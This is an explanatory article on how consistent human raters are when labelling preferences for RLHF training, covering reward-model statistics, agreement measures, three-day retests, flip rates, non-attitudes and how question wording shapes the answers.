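# How reliable human raters are when they label preferences for AI training

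## What a preference label is, and what it means for one to be reliable

Large language models first learn to write by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. This makes them fluent but not helpful, so developers train them further, partly on human opinion. A person, called a *rater*, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The rater may be a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user, and the record of the choice is a *preference label*. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these labels and use them to train the model to give answers that people prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

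RLHF uses a rater's click as a measurement of how good an answer is. This measurement can go wrong in more than one way, and the remedy depends on the type of error.

### From a click to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and it reproduces some of the pairs of summaries that raters compared. In one post, a woman planning her wedding dreads shopping for a dress and is struggling to get her bridal party together. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law, who is coming along to the shop. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. Summary B mentions only the fear of crying and offending the mother-in-law. OpenAI's researchers thought A was inaccurate, because the woman never says she doubts whether to try on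 dresses. They thought B was accurate but too narrow. Four raters chose A and three chose B.

OpenAI chose this pair to show a hard case. It usually collected only one label per pair, to cover more pairs. With one label, the record would have shown a winner but not that the raters disagreed.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used preference labels to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise labels, all from the same person. OpenAI used the labels to train a second network, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. In the last stage, which involved no raters, the language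 model wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Anthropic collected labels in live conversation. The rater wrote a message, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, and continued the conversation from there. The team largely let raters decide what counted as helpful.

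### Turning choices into scores

A rater supplies a choice, while the reward model has to produce a score. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the two:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ, the logistic function, turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Developers then fit the scores so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as a sum over all labels of

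−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. If the next rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chooses B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. A label for B also changes the scores more, narrowing the gap in proportion to 0.73, whereas a label for A widens it in proportion to 0.27. These changes cancel out when 73 raters in 100 choose A. For the wedding post, with four votes to three, they cancel out at a gap of log(4/3), about 0.29. With a single vote for A, only the other pairs in the data and the limits on training would stop the gap from growing.

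The formula gives each answer a single score that applies to all raters. A four-to-three vote therefore counts as a small difference in quality, whether the seven raters were all unsure or held firm, opposing views.

### Four things that "reliable" can mean

Between-rater agreement is how often different people give the same label to the same pair. Dataset builders publish this figure most often, since they only need to show some pairs to two people.

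Retest agreement is how often one person gives the same label on two occasions. The three raters who chose the narrow summary of the wedding post may care most about accuracy and would choose it again next month, or they may have been close to guessing. The only way to find out is to ask the same raters again, which few labelling projects do.

A preference label is valid if it tracks what it is meant to measure. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward only honest answers, but the raters often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Checking a link takes seconds, but the team had not expected raters to do much fact-checking. In those cases, labels meant to show which reply was more helpful and honest came closer to showing which one looked better sourced. Bai and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on the helpfulness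 data predicted raters' choices with well-calibrated probabilities. This is good evidence that the model's scores captured the raters' choices, but it provides no evidence that those choices were good.

Whether raters make the same errors matters as much as how often they make them. If each rater picks the worse answer 20% of the time, at random and independently of the others, a majority of three picks it about 10% of the time and a majority of nine about 2%. Collecting more labels for each comparison reduces the effect of this *random inconsistency*. But if all nine raters are fooled by the same dead link, their majority is wrong, and adding nine hundred more raters like them would not correct it. Averaging does not remove a *shared bias* of this kind, and its effect on training is a separate question from the effect of noise.

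### Raw agreement and kappa

Take two raters who each judge the same 100 pairs, with the answers placed left and right at random.

| | Rater 2 picks left | Rater 2 picks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks left | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Rater 1 picks right | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 32 = 72 pairs, a raw agreement of 72%. Some of that is luck. Two people choosing blindly, with the same slight leanings to left and right, would agree on 0.52 × 0.56 + 0.48 × 0.44 = 50% of pairs. Cohen's kappa (κ) removes the luck:

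κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. When raters must choose a side and use both sides about equally, kappa is roughly 2 × raw agreement − 1, so 63% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.26.

Kappa can be near zero even when raters almost always agree, if nearly every item gets the same verdict. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how models use remembered preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5%, but kappa was zero because raters who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) has the same pattern on a larger scale. Three experts agreed on 92.6% of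 the items they checked, with a kappa of 0.067. In both cases, there were too few exceptions to show whether the raters would spot the same ones, so the low kappa isn't evidence that the raters were careless.

A high kappa can mislead as well. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one answer includes an impressive-looking but broken link, and the other answer is plainer but better. Two raters who never click on links each choose the linked answer 95% of the time, independently. They agree on about 90% of pairs. Since the linked answer is on the left half the time, their choices divide evenly between left and right, and kappa is 0.81, which a widely used scale classes as "almost perfect". Yet 95% of the labels are wrong. An analyst would have no reason to recalculate kappa using the categories "link" and "no link" without already suspecting the links. With those categories, kappa falls to zero,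 because the raters' shared preference for links now counts as chance agreement.

### Published figures

The raters in OpenAI's summarisation project agreed with one another on 72% of pairs. The researchers who designed the task agreed with one another only 73% of the time (±4 points) on the subset they labelled most, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation for the raters' disagreements. On pairs the researchers discussed, agreement reached about 95%. Discussion may have raised agreement both by correcting misreadings and by leading colleagues to conform.

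The project also took the majority verdict of three raters, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A rough calculation suggests that a good part of the disagreement in summarisation is random inconsistency. If every pair had a right answer, and each person independently found it 83% of the time, two people would agree on 72% of pairs and a majority of three would match a researcher on 78%, close to the observed 77%. If instead 44% of pairs were obvious to everyone and the rest were coin tosses, two people would again agree on 72%, but a majority of three would do no better. The calculation cannot detect mistakes that raters and researchers share.

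InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not produce higher agreement. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, Bai and colleagues report agreement of about 63%, which they call poor. That figure measures agreement between Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers on about 320 samples, not agreement among the crowdworkers.

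Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students in a graduate computing course relabel 720 HH-RLHF pairs, with two students labeling each pair. They could answer "no preference", and the two gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. Their instructions were deliberately general, which probably lowered agreement.

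In other projects, too, what a label means depends on the question raters were asked. Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) either gave one overall preference or judged helpfulness and safety separately. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected four labels on each of 1,752 pairs across eleven kinds of task, from raters who had passed a qualifying test. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people compared arguments. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers marked answers to Brazilian university entrance questions against a rubric, one yes-or-no criterion at a time.

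| Source | What people judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Overall preference | 61.7% | not given |
| *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness alone; safety alone | 69.0%; 66.5% | not given |
| Lyu and colleagues | Better of two answers, all tasks | 67.0% | not given |
| Lyu and colleagues | Open questions; numerical reasoning | 59.5%; 74.3% | not given |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Better of two arguments | 56.0% | α = 0.118 |
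| *BLUEX v2* | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 94.5% | κ = 0.82 |

Krippendorff's alpha (α) is a measure related to kappa that can be used with more than two raters. The rows use different scales. For example, Lyu and colleagues compare each rater with the most common verdict of the other three. But the spread is too wide for these differences to explain. People agree more when they check a stated criterion than when they weigh several qualities at once, as they mostly do in RLHF.

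Some published kappas are far higher, but they can reflect checking or filtering done before the kappa was calculated. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, kappa for ratings of helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two reviewers had checked every annotation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.89 for its successor. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the pairs on which even those three differed widely. The 0.89 measures agreement among the labels that remained, so it is a poor guide to how often two people agree.

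### Disagreement that is not error

Discarding pairs on which raters are divided makes sense if the division means that a rater made a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Diverging Preferences*. They used the individual labels from HelpSteer2, including those for pairs that Nvidia had discarded, and from MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four labels each. Before any filtering, kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. They counted a pair as divided when raters favoured opposite answers and at least one preference was more than slight, which was true of 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. In 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs, each answer had at least one rater who clearly preferred it.

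Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted them by likely cause, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common, in 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample and 38% of the MultiPref sample. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and a reader may reasonably want either. In about a fifth of each sample, the prompt itself was unclear. When told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one model described itself as a database, while the other printed a command prompt. Layout, literary taste and the wording of refusals accounted for many of the other disagreements. Factual errors and broken output were a likely cause in only 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample and 14% of the MultiPref sample.

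Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than from mistakes, but their evidence is a little weaker than that because they inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the raters. When two answers differ in length, a careless click looks the same as a preference for brevity. The three researchers who sorted the disagreements also agreed only moderately on the causes (κ of 0.59 and 0.58). The samples do establish that raters often have sensible reasons to differ. When they do, adding more raters gives a better estimate of how opinion divides, but will not uncover a right answer that the first few missed. Standard Bradley–Terry reward models do not capture this division. In the same study, they favoured one answer about as decisively on divided pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

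### Where human labels are still in use

Developers no longer ask people to judge everything, because a program can check a mathematical result or run a piece of code, and the model can train on the outcome. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that preference labels are used where no such check exists, such as when choosing the better of two poems or the kinder of two tones. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction, and noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data. Selling human comparisons has also become a business. Lambert says Arena, which runs a public leaderboard based on users' votes, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue in 2026, within about eight months of launching a paid testing service for companies.

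AI judges now make many comparisons that people once made, and they are evaluated against human labels. On the Brazilian exam answers in *BLUEX v2*, an AI judge agreed with the two reviewers at kappas of 0.69 and 0.64, below the 0.82 between the reviewers. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an AI judge matched the majority human verdict 72% of the time, while individual people matched one another 56% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the AI judge, because a majority verdict varies less than one person's.

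Evidence on whether AI can replace cheaper human labels is mixed. Yan and colleagues found in 2024 that human raters agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, while AI raters did so about 64% of the time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers text classification rather than preferences, found that language models came closer than crowdworkers to a study's human coders in 11 of 14 cases, though mean alpha was low for both, at 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowdworkers. A model that learned from human labels may also match human judges partly because it has picked up their biases, and a comparison with those same judges would count this in its favour.

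## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

In most of the projects described so far, two raters agreed on between 60% and 75% of pairs. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between raters, and some from individual raters changing their own answers. Only a retest, in which raters judge the same pairs again, can separate the two. The closest such test on preference labels for language models is small.

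### Seventy-five pairs, three days apart

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant used their own ChatGPT account to draw up a profile of themselves and a list of questions they had recently asked. A language model answered each question twice, once with notes about the participant and once without. Participants saw the two answers side by side and said which they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

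Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer as before on 51 of the 75 pairs they judged again.

| First verdict | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These raters had asked the questions themselves, so nobody was better placed to say which answer suited them. Differences in taste between people cannot explain the mismatches, because the study compared each rater only with themselves.

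The overall rate is based on only 75 pairs, so a rough 95% interval runs from 57% to 78%. That interval is calculated as if 75 different people had made the judgements, but only ten did, so one or two unusually erratic participants could move the total. If judgements by the same person were correlated at just 0.1, the interval would widen to about 54% to 82%. The gap between strong and slight preferences is even less certain. If the two were equally stable, a difference of 15 points or more would appear by chance about one time in six.

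The researchers still excluded slight preferences because of that gap, considering them too unstable to use. Of the 673 judgements in which a participant preferred one answer to the other, they used only the 291 strong preferences to build and test their reward model. This retest is weak evidence that stronger preferences are more stable, though that is reasonable to expect.

The repeated pairs were also easier than average in at least one respect. In the main study, participants rated 18% of pairs "about the same", but none of the 75 repeated pairs had received that rating the first time. A random draw would have included about 13 such pairs, so the researchers presumably left them out. They had also used an AI model to screen each participant's 100 candidate pairs and keep the 15 whose answers differed most in substance. This may have made the choices easier too, although two answers can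 differ greatly in content and be equally useful.

### From retest agreement to a flip rate

A retest shows how often two labels match. For training, the more useful number is the flip rate, the share of labels that point the opposite way from the preference they are meant to record. A simple model connects them. Suppose a rater favours one answer in a pair and picks it with probability p each time, independently of what they picked before. The two labels match if both record the favoured answer or if both are flipped, so retest agreement a is

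a = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for the flip rate gives

1 − p = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

With a = 0.68, the square root of 2a − 1 is 0.6, so p is 0.8 and the flip rate is 20%. The rater contradicts themselves on 32% of pairs, but only one of the two labels is flipped in each contradiction. On another 4% of pairs, both labels are flipped, which counts as agreement.

The model assumes that every pair is equally hard, but pairs always vary in difficulty. At the other extreme, the ten participants might have been certain about 36% of pairs and guessed at random on the rest. They would then have matched on 36% plus half of 64%, which is again 68%. If half of the random guesses count as flips, the average flip rate would be 32%. Every other mixture of easy and hard pairs falls between these two cases, so a retest figure gives a range for the flip rate.

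| Retest agreement | Flip rate if all pairs are equally hard | Flip rate if pairs are either certain or coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 31% | 43% |
| 68% | 20% | 32% |
| 74% | 15% | 26% |
| 78% | 13% | 22% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% |

If all pairs are equally hard, every pair has a favoured answer that more labels would reveal, but if some are certain and the rest are coin tosses, nearly two thirds of pairs have no favoured answer. Asking the same rater a third time would not distinguish these cases, since all three labels would match on 52% of pairs in both. Asking ten times would, because all ten labels would match on about 11% of pairs in the first case and about 36% in the second.

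A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rater's retest agreement. A returning rater can slip on either the first label or the second, while a model that always picks the answer the rater usually favours misses only when the single label it is checked against is a slip. If retest agreement is 73.9%, the best achievable accuracy is between 74% and 85%, depending on how difficulty varies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% retest agreement on strong preferences, which suggests that there was little left to learn, but the model may have had a good deal of room to improve.

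The 68% could give a poor estimate of p for several reasons. One is that raters may remember what they chose, especially when the question was their own. If they recalled and repeated their first choice on a fifth of the pairs, they would have agreed with themselves on only 60% of the rest, and the flip rate on those pairs would be at least 28%.

The middle option, by contrast, lowers measured agreement. If a participant first said "A slightly better" and later said "about the same", the pair counts as a mismatch even though the participant never preferred B. The study does not report how many of the 24 mismatches were of this kind. If 13 were, roughly in line with the 18% of "about the same" verdicts in the main study, only 11 would be real reversals. Agreement among the 62 pairs with a clear preference both times would then be 82%, and the flip rate under the equal-difficulty model would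 fall from 20% to about 10%.

Consistency can also come from habit rather than preference. Someone who always picks the answer on the left will agree with themselves perfectly if the layout stays the same. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) avoided this by reversing the order of the two answers when showing a pair again. Its raters judged how similar two AI answers were, on a scale of one to five, rather than which was better. Across 24 repeats, they gave exactly the same score for overall similarity 16 times and never moved by more than one point. When a rater has to choose the better answer instead, a small shift near the middle is enough to reverse the label.

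### Larger retests on related tasks

Dsouza and Kovatchev had students relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset in two formats at different times. In one format, the student chose the better answer or "no preference". In the other, the student scored each answer from one to five, and the researchers inferred a preference from the scores. The same student's two preferences matched 60% of the time, hardly more than the 59% match between different students who both chose directly.

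Students look more consistent when "no preference" is treated as compatible with either side. By that measure, they agreed with themselves on 88% of pairs and reversed their preference on only 12%. Two different students making direct choices contradicted each other on 19%. Most of the students' inconsistency therefore came from switching between a preference and no preference, and the same could be true of the ten participants in the three-day retest. The comparison is not clean, because the format changed along with the date, and Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that scoring and choosing may measure somewhat different things.

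Retests that hold the format fixed and collect far more repeated judgements are available only for tasks other than preference. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers in the United States label 200 short English texts, 50 for each of four tasks, and then label them all again two weeks later. Thirty people started the first task and 16 completed everything, which gives 3,200 repeated labels. In the two social judgement tasks, workers decided whether a text was offensive and whether its tone was positive, negative or objective. In the two linguistic tasks, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and whether an expression refers to something.

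| Task | Possible labels | Retest agreement | Between-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Reference | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Raters changed about a quarter of their labels. The steadiest rater repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least steady 67.5%, so the changes did not come from just a few careless people. In an earlier study of hate speech by some of the same researchers, with a similar interval between labelings and the same recruitment site, raters repeated 74.5% of their labels.

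The researchers had picked texts on which earlier raters had disagreed, so raters probably repeat their answers more often on ordinary texts. On the other hand, all the raters had perfect approval records on Prolific, and those who finished both rounds were probably more conscientious than those who dropped out. The flip-rate formula applies only to the two tasks with two labels. If all texts were equally hard, it would give a flip rate of about 15% for offensive language and 11% for reference.

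Comparing the two kinds of agreement on the same texts shows roughly where the disagreement comes from. If all raters had the same chance of giving each label to a text, they would agree with one another exactly as often as with themselves. Different raters disagreed on 33.3% of labels, and the same rater disagreed with their own earlier answer on 25.8%. So about three quarters of the disagreement between raters would remain if they all shared the same views but wavered as much as they did. The other 7.5 points reflect lasting differences between raters. With two labels, the gap between the two disagreement rates equals twice the variance, across raters, in the chance of choosing a given label. For offensive language, the gap was 6.1 points, which means that raters' chances of calling a given text offensive typically differed from the average by about 17 percentage points. If raters remembered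 their first answers, they would agree with themselves more often, and the differences between raters would look larger than they are.

The largest gap was in entailment, which researchers usually treat as objective. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected lasting differences of opinion mainly in the social tasks, but they did not find that pattern. So it would be unwise to assume that raters are more consistent on matters of fact than on matters of taste.

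Few other studies report retest agreement, so these results are hard to compare. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language processing research and found 56 that reported it. More than half of those concerned machine translation. Judges in translation contests have often ranked several translations of the same sentence, and have sometimes ranked the same set twice. Their rankings yield pairwise labels, much as InstructGPT's did. But a translation judge can check each translation against the source sentence, and someone choosing the better of two pieces of advice has no such reference.

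Even among the 56 papers, 15 did not give enough detail to establish how long raters waited before labeling an item again. Most of the others repeated items within a single session, when raters could still remember their answers. Two of the papers varied the interval, and both found that consistency fell as it grew. One compared a week, two weeks and a month for a task in which people match words across languages, and the other compared intervals from a few minutes to a few days for ratings on a scale. A consistency figure from a single session therefore likely overstates how consistent raters are when a developer collects labels over months.

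Repeated labels may not come from the same rater. *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual language model, describes a second round of human comparisons on 100 prompts in each of five languages. The labels matched those of the first round 67.4% of the time on average, which is close to the result of the three-day retest. But the report describes this figure as agreement between raters, so it doesn't measure how often one person repeats a verdict. Results can still change a lot between rounds. In French, the model's win rate against a rival fell from 72% in the first round to 58% in the second.

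### When people score the same reply again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for unplanned repeats in PRISM, a public dataset in which people talk to language models and score the replies on a 100-point scale. Some participants had typed the same thing more than once, received the same reply and scored it again. They were scoring single replies rather than choosing between two, so a changed score doesn't necessarily mean that they would have reversed a preference.

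The researchers examined 683 pairs of similar exchanges, each pair scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs, or 20%. This is not a retest result, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts and identical replies. The other 71 differed in prompt or reply, so giving them different scores was not a contradiction. In 44 of the 65 identical pairs, the same model had written both replies. The study doesn't report how many identical exchanges received similar scores, so we can't calculate how often raters were inconsistent on them.

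Within those 44 cases, the scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One person typed "Hello" on three occasions, received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four groups.

- They classed 25 cases (57%) as *non-attitudes*, meaning that the person had no preference to report and gave a score because the task required one. The greeting is their leading example. Another is a correct answer to the question of whether a geocache may be buried, which one person scored 89 and then 15.
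- Fourteen cases (32%) were *constructed preferences*, which people put together while answering. Asked whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, a chatbot declined to take a side, and the same person scored the reply 87 and 54. One can reasonably see such a reply as balanced or as evasive.
- Four cases (9%) were *measurement artifacts*, in which the person seemed to have misread the reply or the task. A chatbot that merely repeated the user's question received 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.
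- One case (2%) was a real but unsettled preference. A chatbot agreed with a political statement about leaders of insurrections, and the person scored it 63 and 85.

To classify each case, the researchers coded it on five features and then made an overall judgement. The features were what kind of content it was, how good the reply was, how the scores were spread, whether there were several conflicting ways to judge it, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They classed all 18 cases of generic small talk as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or requests for a piece of work, and they take this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. The argument is partly circular, because they classed small talk as a non-attitude on the grounds that they could not imagine a stable preference about it.

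The scores also cannot establish that a rater had no real attitude. A person might give a greeting 100 one time because nothing is wrong with it and 50 another time because nothing is special about it, without changing their opinion of it. That would be a problem with the scale, and having raters choose between two replies would partly avoid it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that different researchers might sort borderline cases differently and that they cannot observe what a person was thinking. They also note that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among labels in general, because they selected only inconsistent cases. Their percentages describe 44 unusual cases in one dataset and should not be applied to preference labels as a whole.

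### Why raters switch

When a rater gives the same text two different labels, the labels alone don't reveal why. Abercrombie and colleagues tried to infer the cause from how consistently raters agreed with themselves and with one another. If raters repeat their own labels but disagree with one another, they probably hold different views. If they are inconsistent in both respects, the text is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor. To test this, two researchers read the texts and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed on the marks, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47, and the marks they settled on did not predict either kind of agreement. The experiment therefore did not support the idea, though it may still be right.

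Inattention is the simplest explanation and surely accounts for some switching, as the high scores for a chatbot that repeated the question suggest, but it is less convincing as the whole explanation. A rater who clicks at random still picks the favoured answer half the time, so a flip rate of 20% would require random clicks on 40% of judgements, which is a lot for people choosing between answers to their own questions. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. In a second dataset, they found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the difference between steadier and less steady raters. These points count against a distinct group of bad raters, but good raters may still have lapses, since a person can pass every attention check and still skim some pairs.

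How developers should treat their raters depends partly on how much switching is due to inattention. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing raters some items twice and tying their pay to how often they agree with themselves, because a fully committed rater should be highly consistent. If careful raters switch often, the scheme would penalise some of them for honestly reporting what they thought each time. It would also reward raters who learned to always choose the response on the left.

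Many switches probably happen because the two answers are close in quality. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this if one reads its probabilities as describing a single person. A score gap of 1.39 then means that a rater picks the better answer 80% of the time. Economists have treated choices between gambles in a similar way, since people offered the same two gambles twice often switch. If the answers are close, a flipped label does little harm, because the rater loses little by receiving either one. The lower agreement on slight preferences fits this explanation, as far as such a small sample can show. The strong preferences fit it less well, because on 12 of the 46 pairs where participants had called one answer "much better", they no longer preferred it three days later. Either their sense of a large difference was unstable, or something other than closeness caused the switches.

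Some raters may have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues take as their starting point a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse of people who had answered the same political questions on separate occasions. On several issues, their earlier answers did little to predict their later ones, and Converse concluded that many respondents had no stable attitude and had answered anyway. Later researchers suggested that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that answers shift markedly when a survey offers "don't know" as an option.

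Judging two texts on a screen is more concrete than giving a view on national policy, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept, and raters probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better. The three-day retest is some further evidence that non-attitudes were not the main cause of changed answers in that study, because participants could have said "about the same" but had initially chosen a side on all 75 pairs. Many projects make raters choose, so most preference labels have less protection against non-attitudes.

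Some raters will have changed their minds. In three days, a rater may have solved the problem they had asked about, or read enough AI answers to grow tired of a certain style. Both labels were then correct when the rater gave them, but the first is out of date. Changed minds and fading memory would explain the decline in consistency over longer intervals equally well. Asking raters the same question three times would help distinguish the two explanations. If raters change their minds and keep their new preference, the first and third labels should match less often than labels from neighbouring sessions, whereas every pair of sessions should match equally often if raters waver at random and do not remember their choices.

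The remaining explanation is that raters work out a preference when someone asks for it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have a complete ranking of their options and build a preference from whichever considerations come to mind. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had reported one sign of this in 1971, when they found that people can choose one option over another but put a higher number on the one they rejected. Something similar may explain the mismatch between scores and choices among Dsouza and Kovatchev's students.

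In the wedding post from OpenAI's summarisation project, one summary was broader and the other more accurate. A rater who thinks of accuracy first will choose the more accurate summary, but the same rater will choose the broader one on a day when they think of coverage first. Both choices reveal something the rater cares about, and neither is careless. This would help explain why people agree more when they check a stated criterion, since the instructions then determine which consideration comes first.

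If the considerations that come to a rater's mind vary by chance, the resulting errors will be random and make the rater's answers inconsistent. But the wording of the question or the layout of the page can bring the same consideration to every rater's mind. Raters will then form similar preferences from it, and do so again when they see the same page a week later. Retest agreement and agreement between raters will both be high, even if a small change to the page would have led most raters to choose the other answer.

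## How wording, layout and working conditions change the answer

People often choose differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive an operation than when they hear that 10% die, although both statements give the same information. Psychologists call such a difference in wording or presentation *framing*. Every labelling project has to choose how to word its question, what format the answer takes and how to arrange the screen, and it usually uses the same design for all its raters.

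Any choice of wording, layout or working conditions may push most raters the same way, creating a shared bias, or sway them in different directions, adding only random inconsistency. Researchers often report how large an effect is but not whether it has a common direction, which matters more for training.

### The wording of the question

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested different questions on people who compared routes in a simple driving game rather than AI answers. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. Participants practised driving first, so they knew the rules.

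Suppose the destination is ten moves away. Route A takes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, while route B takes three moves straight toward the destination. A has scored −1 so far and B has scored −3. But A is now 13 moves from the destination and B only 7, so the best possible final scores are 36 for A and 40 for B. A has the better result so far, even though B reflects better decisions.

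The researchers showed separate groups of nine people the same pairs of routes and asked each group one of three questions. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards the route with more points so far. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved choices towards the better decisions, but by too little to rule out chance.

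In a follow-up with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would give weight to where the vehicle ended up, even if it got there by luck. The question did not significantly shift choices in that direction, but it did shift them significantly towards the better decisions. The question about decision-making, which the researchers had written to produce that second shift, again had no significant effect.

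The groups were small, and the statistical tests compared labels rather than people, so one or two unusual participants could account for a significant result. If the two significant shifts are real, they have a common direction, and asking more people the same question would only reproduce them. Wording also seems to affect what a system learns. In the first experiment, labels from both reworded questions trained a near-optimal driver more often than labels from the neutral question, provided the learning algorithm assumed the matching way of judging routes.

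Questions about immediate outcomes and about decision-making differ in substance, and someone who answers them differently has understood them. The difference in answers is therefore not framing in the strict sense. A rater asked only which answer is "better" must choose which of many such questions to answer. The follow-up suggests that developers can't reliably predict how a given wording will affect that choice.

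Ghafouri and colleagues looked for framing effects, where rewording a request changes how people rate it, in PluriHarms, a public dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. They used software to find seven pairs of prompts that had similar text and were rated by the same people, and judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. Those three pairs gave 281 cases of one person scoring both versions. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

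| Pair judged equivalent | Mean harm, first wording | Mean harm, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

These pairs may not be equivalent. Similar text doesn't guarantee equivalence, since the same search also matched a prompt about winning the trust of children under 12 with one about teenagers aged 14 to 16, which the researchers rightly treated as different. A single researcher then decided which pairs were equivalent. The Goldman Sachs prompts are both harmless, but one asks about senior executives' degrees and the other about the chief executive's college. One app prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed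 steps without that assurance. In a pair about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues expected a lower harm rating for the prompt that mentioned wanting to avoid the risks, and by that rule the app prompts are not equivalent either.

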